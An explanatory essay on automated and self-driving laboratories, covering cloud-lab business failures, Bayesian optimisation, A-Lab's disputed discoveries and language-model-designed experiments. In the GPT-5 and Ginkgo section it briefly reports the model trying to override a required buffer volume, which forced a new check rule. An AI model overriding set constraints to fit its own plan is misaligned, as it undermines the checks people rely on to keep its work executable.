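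Observers have offered several explanations for the failure. Shelby Newsad, an investor quoted in *Heuristics for lab robotics*, argues that the early cloud laboratories offered too many kinds of experiment to make any one of them easy. Keoni Gandall, who founded a laboratory robotics company, said a Transcriptic customer had to buy an enzyme from a supplier, ship it to the laboratory, pay to have it moved into a suitable tube and then write the whole procedure. By that point, the customer might as well have done the experiment themselves. Brian Naughton, who made a protein through Transcriptic, wrote in 2016 that it was hard and sometimes expensive to tell his own errors from the company's.

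The essay contrasts this with Plasmidsaurus, which began by only sequencing plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. Customers post a tube and receive the sequence. The company came to dominate that market, then added other kinds of sequencing. Its success fits the break-even rule, because one standard service brings in many runs for each set-up, whereas a general laboratory spreads its orders over many methods. The automation engineers interviewed for the essay also doubted that the early companies had simply arrived too soon, because laboratory machinery has not changed very much since then.

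This explanation is plausible for Strateos, but it is an inference. The company did not publish the accounts or order volumes needed to test it, and losing Lilly's business or failing to raise more money would fit the known events equally well.

### How Emerald and Ginkgo have continued

Emerald has survived with a similar offer. *Heuristics for lab robotics* reports that Emerald's staff held steady at about 170 over the two years before the essay was published. New customers have to contact the company before they can order anything, whereas Transcriptic aimed to let anyone log in and run an experiment. Emerald is private, so its survival doesn't show whether it is profitable.

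Emerald's use of technicians may have helped, because it can offer a method before there are enough orders to justify automating it, then automate it later if demand grows. The two companies also charged differently. According to *Support academic access to automated cloud labs to improve reproducibility* (Armer, Letronne and DeBenedictis, 2023), Emerald charged more than $250,000 for general access, while Strateos charged more than $100,000 to automate and run a single method. An Emerald customer whose project changed direction could presumably try another method under the same contract, while a Strateos customer might have had to pay for another set-up.

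Ginkgo has moved from engineering cells for clients towards selling the automation it uses. It licensed Transcriptic's robotics software in 2017 and later acquired Zymergen, which first developed Ginkgo's carts. R&D World's *Ginkgo's CEO says biotech needs its Waymo moment* reports that in February 2026 Ginkgo made autonomous laboratories an investment priority for the year. It has since sold its biosecurity business. According to index.vn's *Ginkgo Bioworks Q1 2026 earnings call highlights*, Ginkgo now pursues the new strategy mainly by selling services that run on Nebula and selling autonomous laboratories to other organisations.

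Ginkgo also reported burning less cash in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but this is not yet evidence that autonomous laboratories pay for themselves. The company still spent more cash than it took in, and some of the improvement may have come from selling a division and closing sites.

Selling a laboratory is safer for the supplier than renting one out, because the buyer then bears the risk of having too few experiments to run. Strateos moved toward selling in 2023, as Ginkgo has, although Ginkgo has also kept its shared laboratory. Ginkgo's carts are of little use to a small laboratory that runs few repeats. *Heuristics for lab robotics* points out that buyers need more runs to justify such expensive systems, which make most sense for drug companies that already perform thousands of experiments a week.

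According to the same essay, most laboratory automation companies are nevertheless likely to end up running cloud laboratories. A central laboratory with enough orders can keep its robots busy and make its own reagents, which lowers prices and attracts more orders. This argument is sound if customers want similar things. One reader objected that the heads of university laboratories run them as separate domains and often won't share even a large bottle of reagent, much less a robotic facility.

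### Why academics rarely use cloud laboratories

Price is the most obvious obstacle. Fees are high, and Armer and colleagues found that contracts lasted at least a year. A Federation of American Scientists interview about a 2022 grant programme put a year's access at about $300,000, a sum that very few academic groups could pay from their discretionary funds. Universities also charge research groups for laboratory space through overheads on their grants, so unlike a startup without its own laboratory, an academic group that uses a cloud laboratory in effect pays for facilities twice.

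Grants were also hard to get. In early 2023 the main US funders had no stated policy on cloud laboratories, and applicants usually need preliminary results, which they could not get without first paying for access. The Bioautomation Challenge, the programme discussed in the interview, tried to solve this problem by giving academic groups a free trial.

Even with free access, a group has to learn a new way of working. Armer and colleagues found few experienced users and few published protocols that newcomers could adapt, so most had to start from scratch. Arias and Taylor say that users still need bench experience, because the software does not teach good practice and someone who has never done an experiment by hand will struggle to guess where it went wrong. A forum post, *What's holding back outsourcing to cloud labs*, raises the concern that students learn to design experiments partly by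 doing the routine work that a cloud laboratory would take away.

Arias and Taylor found that Emerald lacked some methods they needed and that troubleshooting there was hard. These problems are especially awkward for academics because so much of their work is unusual. At their own bench, Arias and Taylor could improvise with what they had, but at Emerald the software had to support every change, including particular patterns of heating and cooling. The company added some functions for them but was much less likely to make large changes. Arias and Taylor expect fewer errors and easier troubleshooting as the technology improves, but they regard the loss of flexibility as inherent in a large laboratory that has to run reliably for many users. Many academic projects are also too small to gain much from running hundreds of samples at once.

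Carnegie Mellon University has tried to remove some of these obstacles. It sponsored an account with Emerald, negotiated a bulk rate and trained its researchers, then worked with the company to build its own cloud laboratory. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) identifies it as the first at a university. This arrangement spares each research group from having to find $250,000 and combines many small projects into a larger volume of orders, but it does not make the methods more flexible.

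### Public money for set-up costs

Government grants can fund automation that would not be commercially profitable. In 2025, NSF offered up to $100 million for a network of programmable cloud laboratories. In 2026, it awarded $380 million to 20 teams, an average of $19 million each. *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), a summary by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, describes a bipartisan bill that would direct NSF to set up a national network of cloud laboratories to generate biological data.

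Some of the money will go to Ginkgo, which announced in August that it expected to supply carts and software to four university laboratories, three of them in the NSF network (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026). It planned about 11 carts for the University of Maryland and five for Northwestern University.

The laboratories in that announcement are more specialised than Transcriptic was. Northwestern's will focus on making proteins without living cells, Maryland's on biological manufacturing, and the California Institute of Technology's on determining molecular structures by electron diffraction. Specialisation should allow each laboratory to do more runs per set-up. One of the network's first users, the biotechnology company Asimov, plans to make and test proteins in bulk at Boston University, which is repetitive work well suited to automation. It plans to use the results to train models that predict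 how easy a protein is to manufacture.

A network of specialist laboratories could still serve a varied project if experiments can move between them, as Asimov expects, but someone would have to pack the samples at one laboratory and unpack them at the next. NSF's call for proposals, *Test Bed*, describes laboratories that will combine "technological and human capacity", and the programme for the teams' first meeting, EBRC's *National Network of AI-Programmable Cloud Laboratories Summit*, includes a session on keeping humans in the loop.

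## Robotic platforms that choose their own chemistry and materials experiments

Most self-driving laboratories in chemistry and materials science run one kind of experiment many times, which the break-even rule favours. Their builders automate one family of procedures, such as mixing liquids in vials or heating powders, and software chooses which version to run next.

### The closed loop, step by step

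People start the loop by setting a goal and a search space. The goal has to be something an instrument can measure, such as the amount of hydrogen a mixture gives off. The search space might be ten ingredients and the range of amounts allowed for each.

The software fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict how untried experiments would turn out. It scores the candidates, and machines run the best-scoring one or few. An instrument measures the outcome, the software adds it to the data, and the model makes new predictions. The cycle repeats until a result is good enough, the budget runs out, or further rounds stop improving the results.

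Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, treat choosing experiments as a decision problem. In each round, the software uses earlier experiments to pick the next one from a feasible set, which excludes, for example, unsafe mixtures and liquids too thick for the pipettes. They warn that instruments drift and reagents age. The same experiment may give a different result in the third week than in the first, so a model that ignores these changes will misdirect the search.

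Software has to choose which experiments to run because no laboratory could try them all. A recipe of 32 successive injections, each using one of four reagents, has about 18 billion billion possible versions.

Tobias and Wahab describe a 2022 project on the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a common reaction for joining carbon-based molecules. The search space had 11 pairs of starting materials and, for each pair, 84 combinations of catalyst, solvent, base and temperature. People did much of the physical work, dispensing the liquids, loading the vials and analysing the products by hand. The project still found conditions that gave a much better yield than a widely used standard.

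### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation is the most widely adopted method for choosing experiments. Lee and colleagues attribute its wide use to the relatively small number of experiments it needs. For each untried candidate, its model predicts a result and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The uncertainty is usually smaller for candidates that resemble past experiments.

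A scoring rule called an acquisition function combines the two numbers. One common rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting any result that falls short as zero. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the formula is

EI = (m − b) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), where z = (m − b) / s

Here m is the predicted result, s is its uncertainty (the standard deviation) and b is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the chance that a value drawn from a standard bell curve falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of that curve at z. A candidate can score well because its predicted result is high or because its prediction is uncertain.

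Suppose the goal is to produce as much hydrogen as possible, and the best mixture so far has produced 20 units. The software is choosing among three others.

| Candidate | Predicted result (m) | Uncertainty (s) | z | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a small change to the best mixture | 21 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| B, an unfamiliar mixture | 19 | 6 | −0.17 | 1.93 |
| C, similar to some poor mixtures | 15 | 3 | −1.67 | 0.06 |

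For A, Φ(z) is 0.84 and φ(z) is 0.24, so the expected improvement is 1 × 0.84 + 1 × 0.24, or 1.08. A has an 84 per cent chance of beating the current best result, but probably by very little. B has only a 43 per cent chance but could beat it by a wide margin, so the software picks B even though its predicted result is below the current best.

If B then produces 24 units, the record rises to 24, and A's expected improvement falls almost to zero even if the prediction for A stays the same. The model also raises its predictions for mixtures similar to B, and the search moves towards them. If B had produced only 12 units, the record would have stayed at 20 and A would probably have come next.

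Laboratories usually run several samples at once, so the software has to choose experiments in batches. The 16 highest-scoring candidates, for example, might be almost identical, so it also has to pick experiments that differ from one another. Chen and colleagues consider Bayesian optimisation best suited to standalone experiments. If an experiment has many dependent steps and an early mistake shows up only at the end, the software may need to plan the whole sequence.

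### Liverpool's mobile robotic chemist

In *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), Burger, Maffettone and colleagues at the University of Liverpool describe a robot they built that moves around the laboratory and uses separate instruments, much as a chemist would. They used it with a batched Bayesian search to look for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to drive a reaction, for making hydrogen from water. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, varying ten quantities. The best mixtures were six times as active as the first ones.

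The robot weighed solids, dispensed liquids, removed air from the vials, ran the reactions and measured the products, according to Drug Target Review. It found its position by laser scanning and touch, without a vision system. It worked for 172 of the 192 hours and carried out 6,500 manipulations, more than nine per experiment. Benjamin Burger, who built and programmed it, said making the system robust was the biggest challenge. One failure per thousand manipulations would have meant six or seven failures in those eight days.

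This is strong evidence that a robot can run this kind of search for days at a time. The sixfold gain is harder to interpret because it compares the best mixtures with the team's starting point, not with the best photocatalysts from other laboratories. The software had no model of chemical theory, so it could find a good mixture but could not explain why it worked.

The Liverpool group has since tried the approach on other kinds of chemistry. In one project, three robots grew crystals, prepared them and measured them with X-rays, but Tobias and Wahab note that the team ran only one cycle, as a proof of principle. *A mobile robotic process chemist* (Brass, Veeramani and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to process chemistry, in which chemists adapt a reaction for manufacturing. According to the University of Liverpool's *Meet the indefatigable mobile robotic process chemist!* (2026), the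 robot works between an automated reactor and an instrument that analyses the product, and cleans the reactor between runs. Cleaning is a useful addition because a production-style reactor, unlike a disposable vial, has to be reused.

### The Chemputer and its chemical language

Lee and colleagues class the Chemputer, from the Cronin group at the University of Glasgow, as a compact system, whose modules are internal parts such as pumps, valves and heating units. These parts connect directly, which avoids most of the work of carrying samples around and leaves little need for robotic arms. Station-based platforms such as Liverpool's can use a wider range of instruments, but they need more complicated software and precise robots to move samples between instruments.

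A chemical programming language controls the Chemputer. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group followed it with XDL, which turns procedures from the chemical literature into a form that machines can read and run. For example, "heat the mixture to 60 °C and stir for two hours" becomes a heating step with a named vessel, temperature, time and stirring setting. XDL describes the chemistry, and separate software works out which pumps, valves and heaters to use, so in principle another laboratory could run the same file on different equipment.

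XDL records how to perform a synthesis but doesn't choose which one to perform, so a Chemputer following a published recipe is automated but not self-driving. Later projects in programmable synthesis have added the closed loop.

A machine-readable XDL recipe also leaves much of the practical set-up work undone. Liu and colleagues report that deployment still depends on the particular chemistry, and connecting the instruments, procedures and data takes a lot of repeated engineering.

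### How A-Lab plans recipes and heats powders

Berkeley's A-Lab makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them until they react. Powders are hard for robots to handle because they differ in density, hardness and how easily they flow. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the platform handles these differences and how its software plans the recipes.

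The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a database of known and predicted crystal structures. It looked for predicted compounds that were stable or nearly so according to energy calculations. It excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, as well as anything likely to react with air, because A-Lab handles its samples in the open. This left 146 candidates, from which the team selected those whose starting powders were easy to obtain.

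A-Lab bases its first recipes on published procedures. One model, trained on 33,343 procedures from 24,304 publications, finds known materials similar to the target and selects the same starting powders. A second model predicts the temperature. A-Lab generates up to five such recipes for each target.

If none of these attempts turns more than half of the sample into the target, a different algorithm takes over, using chemical theory in place of a general-purpose statistical model. It assumes that powders usually react two at a time, and it records which pairs have reacted and what they formed. It then avoids intermediate products that leave too little energy to drive the final step.

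One target was CaFe₂P₂O₉, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. The first route produced two intermediates that would release only 8 millielectronvolts per atom in forming the target. The algorithm found a route through another intermediate, which would release 77 millielectronvolts per atom in the last step, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent. The growing list of reactions also lets the software skip recipes that would lead to a known dead end.

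Machines carry out every step, from weighing the powders to taking the X-ray measurement. A dispenser weighs the powders into a plastic vial, and a centrifuge mixes them with ethanol and small ceramic balls for nine minutes. A pipette moves the slurry into a heat-resistant cup, where it dries. A robotic arm then loads the cups into four furnaces, each with room for eight samples. The furnaces heat slowly to 300 °C, then faster to the chosen temperature, and hold it for four hours.

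After the samples cool, another arm takes them to be ground. The machine drops a ball into each cup and shakes the cup to break up the sample, then sifts the powder through a steel mesh onto a holder and flattens it with a plastic disc. People load the vials, cups and powders before a campaign, refill the powders as needed and wash the sample holders when the clean ones run out.

### How A-Lab reads an X-ray pattern

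A-Lab identifies its products by X-ray diffraction. The repeating arrangement of atoms in a crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, so a scan across many angles gives a pattern of peaks. A powder that contains several compounds gives overlapping patterns.

A neural network compares the measured pattern with those of compounds that might be present. The team trained it on 200 simulated versions of each compound's pattern, with imperfections such as strained crystals and impurities. The training data had no measured patterns for the targets, so the team calculated their patterns from the predicted structures. The software produces 100 variants of the network and selects the compound that most of them identify.

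Another program checks the answer by Rietveld refinement. It starts from a model of the crystals in the sample, calculates the diffraction pattern they should give, and adjusts the model until that pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The refinement also estimates how much of each compound the sample contains. A-Lab uses that estimate to decide whether a recipe has worked, so an error can mislead readers and misdirect the search.

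### The 2023 claim and the objections

According to Chemistry World (2024), the team reported in November 2023 that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, running about 21 experiments a day. Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon objected publicly to the analysis. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then fully re-examined 43 compounds, the original 41 and two more that the team had made with human help.

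Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the 43 materials was new. Seven were only partial successes, with the target making up less than half of the product. They found at least one serious problem in the analysis of 35 of the other 36. Eighteen had fits so poor that the model of the crystal was meaningless, and three were correctly identified but already known.

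The most common problem, which affected 24 of the 36, concerned the order of the atoms. In a crystal where magnesium and nickel atoms share one type of position, they might alternate in a fixed pattern (ordered) or occupy the positions at random (disordered). The Materials Project represents only ordered versions, but many real compounds are disordered. A database can therefore list an ordered compound as undiscovered when chemists have known the disordered version for decades.

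X-rays can sometimes distinguish an ordered crystal from a random mixture, as they did for Mg₃NiO₄. The predicted ordered crystal should produce extra peaks, including one at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern lacked them. Leeman and colleagues compared the product's atomic spacing with that of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which mix in any proportion. The spacing matched a random mixture with exactly the expected ratio of magnesium to nickel. The product therefore belonged to a family of materials that chemists had studied for years.

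In other cases, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical X-ray diffraction patterns, so diffraction alone cannot tell them apart. Leeman and colleagues argue that someone claiming a new material must first try to explain the data with known ones. They re-analysed five of A-Lab's lead–antimony compounds in this way and concluded that all five were probably disordered compounds that chemists had reported in the 1980s.

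Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show "what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". That is a reasonable defence of the work as a demonstration of automation, but it does little to support the claim that the materials were new, which depends on the analysis being right.

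### The correction and what remains of the claim

*Nature* published a correction in January 2026 (Dairaghi, 2026, *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*). In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team removed one compound that it had mistakenly included in the training data and re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed the new analysis.

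| | 2023 report | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |

The title of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* has also changed, and now ends with "inorganic materials". *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, still gives the original figure of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

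The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it forms either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it, so a known disordered compound can count as a success. The correction therefore does not show that the critics were wrong about 36 of the compounds. The corrected text also states that chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets, and that many samples contained prominent by-products.

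A-Lab's experiment did not establish that it had discovered any new materials, but the evidence that its robots worked is much stronger. They performed 353 experiments in 17 days, and even critics were impressed that robots had taken over so much laborious work and completed the full cycle of making and measuring. The software also had some success in choosing recipes. Of the 36 confirmed targets, 30 were made using recipes based on the literature and six using recipes from an algorithm that learned from failed attempts.

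A-Lab has since become faster. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that it now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, although it still alerts graduate students when something jams overnight. Sisson does not explain the basis for this comparison, which covers the speed of experiments rather than of discoveries.

Dairaghi reports that the Berkeley group's newer software flags ambiguous X-ray patterns for a human expert. Of the 40 successes the team re-analysed, one in ten was ambiguous. If that proportion held for all results, an expert would have about two to check each day at the 2023 rate of 21 experiments a day. If the lab ran several times as many experiments, checking could become a full-time job.

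### What the working platforms have in common

Each of these platforms repeats one family of procedures. Liverpool's original robot varied the ingredients of a mixture but handled every sample in much the same way. A-Lab can make compounds from many elements, but each recipe involves mixing, heating, grinding and measuring. Of the 17 targets it failed to make, 11 were held back by slow reactions. Standard remedies include heating for longer or regrinding the sample partway through, which the algorithm could not order. People reground and reheated some samples by hand and obtained two more targets.

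The builders also chose containers that their machines could handle. A-Lab's powders pass through a few standard vials, cups and holders, and the team built its own equipment where nothing suitable existed. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. These solutions work because every sample follows the same path, so a chemist with a large flask or a sticky solid would need different machines.

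A machine also has to be able to score the result. This is easy when the goal is a quantity such as the amount of hydrogen in a vial. Tobias and Wahab describe a platform at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that designs new molecules, makes them and measures three properties, including the colour of light they absorb most strongly. Another laboratory, SPINBOT, varied ten aspects of how it made solar cells and scored them by their efficiency, which reached more than 23 per cent.

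A-Lab's score was harder to obtain because a person or a program first had to interpret an X-ray pattern, and that interpretation caused the dispute. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues still wrote that every round needs a human to get from analysing results to designing the next experiment. That claim is too broad for a search like Liverpool's, where a formula chooses the next experiment. It fits experiments whose results need expert interpretation, which is why Liu's group gave the task to a language model.

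Newer platforms also focus on one type of problem. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes a laboratory that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions for faster and more selective ways to make industrial chemicals.

### How much design came before autonomy at Argonne

Finding a suitable measurement can take a lot of work, as a project at Argonne National Laboratory shows. The team was looking for solvents for flow batteries, which store energy in liquids. The charged molecules in these liquids break down over time, and how long they last depends partly on the solvent. Air also destroys them, so the experiments had to run without it. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes four attempts to measure the breakdown.

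The team's usual method, electron paramagnetic resonance, detects the unpaired electrons in the charged molecules. It is reliable, but someone has to fill narrow tubes by hand inside a glovebox, a sealed chamber with built-in gloves. The instrument also measures one sample at a time, and good solvents take weeks to test because the charged molecules last that long in them. An earlier study of only 15 combinations took four months of instrument time.

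The team next tried nuclear magnetic resonance, which could follow the products of the breakdown. The instrument had a robot that could handle 120 tubes, but the standard caps let in air, and the usual airtight tubes did not suit the gripper. The researchers improvised seals from silicone rubber and wax, which they had to fit by hand. Each measurement took three to five minutes, so they struggled to follow more than ten samples at once. The signals also overlapped and shifted, so a person had to supervise the analysis.

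Gas chromatography, which separates and measures the products, gave clearer results, but the needle let in a little air each time it pierced a vial's cap. The team surrounded the instrument with nitrogen but still had to keep preparing fresh samples. They made 500 injections over 50 days, and each sample took 15 minutes.

The team solved the problem by measuring colour. The charged liquids are strongly coloured and fade as their molecules break down, so a plate reader can follow hundreds of samples in parallel. This gives much less chemical information than the other methods, but the team accepted that in return for speed. In the first test, air seeped through the plate's seal and bleached the liquid from the top down, so the researchers put the plate readers inside a glovebox. With two readers and a liquid handler to fill the plates, they could run 768 samples a week.

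The plates caused more trouble. Manufacturers design most plates for biology, where the liquids are mainly water, and some battery solvents dissolved the plastic. Condensation on the seals distorted the colour readings. The salts in the final experiments were so thick that the team had to change pipetting speeds tenfold. Once, a misaligned liquid handler picked up the whole plate. None of these problems concerned the choice of experiments, and the team found that the digital part of such a laboratory is often the easiest.

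After the system was running, staff still had to find and prepare about 150 chemicals for the study by hand, on what Robertson and colleagues call a "punishing weekly schedule". The laboratory had to buy more than half of them, often from small suppliers, and this ultimately limited its speed. The robots increased the demand for simple manual work because a faster laboratory uses up prepared chemicals and clean containers more quickly.

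The software's choices made the search only two to three times as efficient as a well-designed random trial. Changing a single atom can alter how a chemical behaves, so results from one solvent were often a poor guide to the next. The advantage shrank further as the team worked through the available chemicals. The system was still finding promising solvents when the team stopped, but each new one had become too expensive to find.

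## Language models that design experiments for robotic laboratories

The software in most self-driving laboratories only picks points in a search space that people have defined. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read papers and suggest ingredients that nobody listed. Given a goal in ordinary words, it can also draft a protocol, write the instrument code, read the data and propose the next round of experiments.

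In the example of the drug and the gene, a biologist could ask the model to find the lowest dose that reliably switches the gene on. The model could look up doses other laboratories have used, lay out a plate that includes untreated cells for comparison, and write the instructions for the liquid handler. If the RNA signal vanished at high doses, the model might suggest checking whether the drug had killed the cells, whereas a Bayesian optimiser would receive only the low readings.

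*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, concludes that language models give automated laboratories a flexible interface, access to knowledge and the ability to combine steps into plans. But the laboratories still have the same engineering requirements, including instruments that can carry out whatever the model plans.

### Coscientist's experiments in 2023

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an early demonstration from Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's GPT-4 planned the work and could issue four commands, which searched the web, ran Python code, looked up technical documentation or started an experiment.

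Coscientist's main chemistry test used an Opentrons liquid handler. The team supplied a plate of reagents and asked for the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling and a similar reaction, the Sonogashira coupling. Coscientist looked up the reactions, chose suitable starting materials, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. It got the name of one command wrong for a heating and shaking module released after GPT-4's training data ended, then consulted the manual and corrected the program, which ran successfully. Chemical analysis found the expected product from each reaction. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the experimental decisions.

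Coscientist also wrote an order for Emerald Cloud Lab, one of whose employees co-wrote the paper. Because GPT-4 lacked knowledge of Emerald's Symbolic Lab Language, the team gave it the documentation. It then wrote a valid call to *ExperimentHPLC* for a standard sample of caffeine. The model contributed little, since Emerald's software chose the column, solvents and gradient by default and technicians presumably loaded the sample. The order ran, but an air bubble entered the instrument along with the sample. Boiko and colleagues concluded that cloud laboratories need automated quality checks.

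The team used published datasets, rather than a laboratory, to test how well Coscientist chose experiments. The model picked reaction conditions from a dataset, received the recorded yield and tried again, up to 20 times. It outperformed a standard Bayesian optimiser. GPT-4 might have seen the datasets in training, but some of its first guesses were poor, which suggests that it had not memorised them.

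### The GPT-5 and Ginkgo experiment

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo published a much larger experiment, in which GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make a protein without living cells (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*).

Cell-free protein synthesis uses cells' protein-making machinery outside the cells. Scientists break open bacteria to get lysate, a liquid that contains this machinery. They then add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with energy sources, salts, amino acids and other ingredients. The ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict. The test protein was an engineered jellyfish protein that glows green. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, it is a common benchmark because the glow gives a fast, unambiguous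 signal. A plate reader could therefore score every mixture by its brightness.

GPT-5 designed 384-well plates. Each plate tested 78 mixtures in four wells each, alongside controls and samples of known concentration. Each reaction was 20 microlitres, less than half a drop. Ginkgo's carts dispensed the ingredients, incubated the plates, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. Software returned the results to GPT-5, which took about an hour to analyse them and propose new experiments.

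Every design had to pass a software check before it reached the robots. The check used a schema, a set of rules for a valid plate, which covered the layout, the controls, the number of copies, the reagents in stock and the allowed volumes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says the aim was to prevent "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but which a robot could not carry out. Some designs failed, so the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as they needed.

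| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 had no earlier results and relied on what it had learned in training |
| 1 | 32 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Extra reagents, which GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | Internet access, data analysis tools, a paper describing the existing record, more detailed data, and improved DNA and lysate |
| 4 | 62 | No major change |
| 5 | 128 | The team selected designs with a scoring guide that experts had written |

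The work took six months. OpenAI reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over the six rounds. The preprint gives similar totals for the whole project but attributes only 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures to GPT-5's designs in those rounds.

### Where the 40 per cent saving came from

The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, set by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. The yield per litre was also 27 per cent higher. Smith and colleagues took the Stanford figures from that group's published results, so differences between the two laboratories could explain some of the gap.

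The $422 figure comes from reactions that Ginkgo's staff ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. The Stanford group had used the same kind of tube, which gives the mixture more oxygen than a small well does. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same recipe yielded about a tenth as much protein, 0.29 grams per litre, which was only slightly more than the estimated yield of the Stanford recipe in such plates (about 0.25). Another of GPT-5's recipes reached 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, although its results varied widely.

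By a rough estimate from the published costs, about half of the saving came from the higher yield, which reflects both GPT-5's recipes and the staff's improvements to the DNA and lysate. Most of the rest came from using less lysate and DNA, which together made up over 90 per cent of the cost of the Stanford mixture. The staff seem to have chosen these smaller amounts, since Ginkgo's standard procedure put the same amounts of lysate and DNA into every well. GPT-5 did choose cheaper reagents, but these account for only around a tenth of the saving.

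### The negative volume of water

Two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Scientific American that when GPT-5 gained access to new reagents, its designs included as many as possible and specified a negative amount of water. Ginkgo's technicians ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger total volume than the design specified.

The preprint gives a somewhat different account of what seems to be the same incident. GPT-5 tried to override the required two microlitres of buffer to make room for other reagents, which pushed the total above 20 microlitres. The team then added a rule to the check to prevent this from happening again. The technicians had evidently judged that a slightly fuller well would do no harm. Without them, the system would have had to reject the plate or follow a prewritten rule.

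In the other flawed plate, GPT-5 made a mistake converting nanolitres to microlitres, and every well received only glucose and ribose. The plate produced no protein. The check had let it through, presumably because a robot can dispense both sugars.

Smith and colleagues cite the two flawed plates, less than 1 per cent of the total, as evidence that GPT-5 rarely hallucinated. But the total includes only designs that had passed the check, so GPT-5's own error rate must have been higher.

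### What people did in the Ginkgo experiment

Ginkgo Bioworks announced that the system had worked with "minimal human involvement". Smith and colleagues specify that people mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents and consumables. In their list of contributions, they credit 27 people with some of the hands-on work but do not say how many hours those people spent on it.

Eight of them made the lysate by growing bacteria in five-litre vessels, washing and freezing the cells, breaking them open and spinning the liquid twice to clear it. Seven made the DNA template, which an outside company then produced in bulk. Others mixed stock solutions, purified protein for the standards, loaded the carts and did the manual experiments. Another group monitored the laboratory remotely.

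Staff also solved practical problems that GPT-5 could only point out. In its early notebook entries, the model flagged the variation between supposedly identical wells, which exceeded 40 per cent. The staff diluted some stock solutions so that the dispenser could transfer them more accurately, changed others that were forming solid particles, and tested the new solutions by hand. The median variation on a plate was then 17 per cent.

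GPT-5 came out in August 2025. A newer model would probably make fewer design mistakes, but people would still have to grow the bacteria and load the carts.

### How much of the result was due to GPT-5

The biggest improvement came in round 3, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, analysis tools and Jewett's paper at the same time as Ginkgo improved the DNA and lysate (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). Jewett called the resulting recipe "broadly similar" to his own and said it was hard to know how much his group's work had helped.

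Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 did more than try many combinations. Before it had access to Jewett's paper, it suggested replacing expensive ingredients called nucleoside triphosphates with cheaper related compounds. The same substitution was central to the Stanford group's saving. But GPT-5 was not compared with a standard optimisation algorithm designing a matching set of plates. Ginkgo also tested more than 29,000 mixtures, compared with the Stanford group's 1,231, so the number of experiments could explain much of the success.

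The recipes may not work as well for other proteins. When Ginkgo tried one recipe on 12 more proteins, six appeared clearly on a gel, a routine test for protein, and a different test detected nine.

The experiment is good evidence that a language model can search quickly within one assay that robots can already run. It provides little evidence about whether a model can choose its own methods, because Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols and the team deliberately restricted GPT-5 to deciding what went into the wells. People also chose the problem and the measure of success. Nature reports that other researchers doubt whether such systems would help with experiments that have no clear measure of progress.

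### Later studies and who moved the samples

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, published in August 2026, describes how its Claude models designed small proteins to bind to particular targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, did all the laboratory work of making and testing the proteins, and supplied the methods, much as a contract research organisation would. Adaptyv Bio says that pipetting robots handled the protein synthesis, which was again cell-free. Vonk (2026), in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*, reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs bound, and that Claude found at least one working binder for 14 of the 15 targets.

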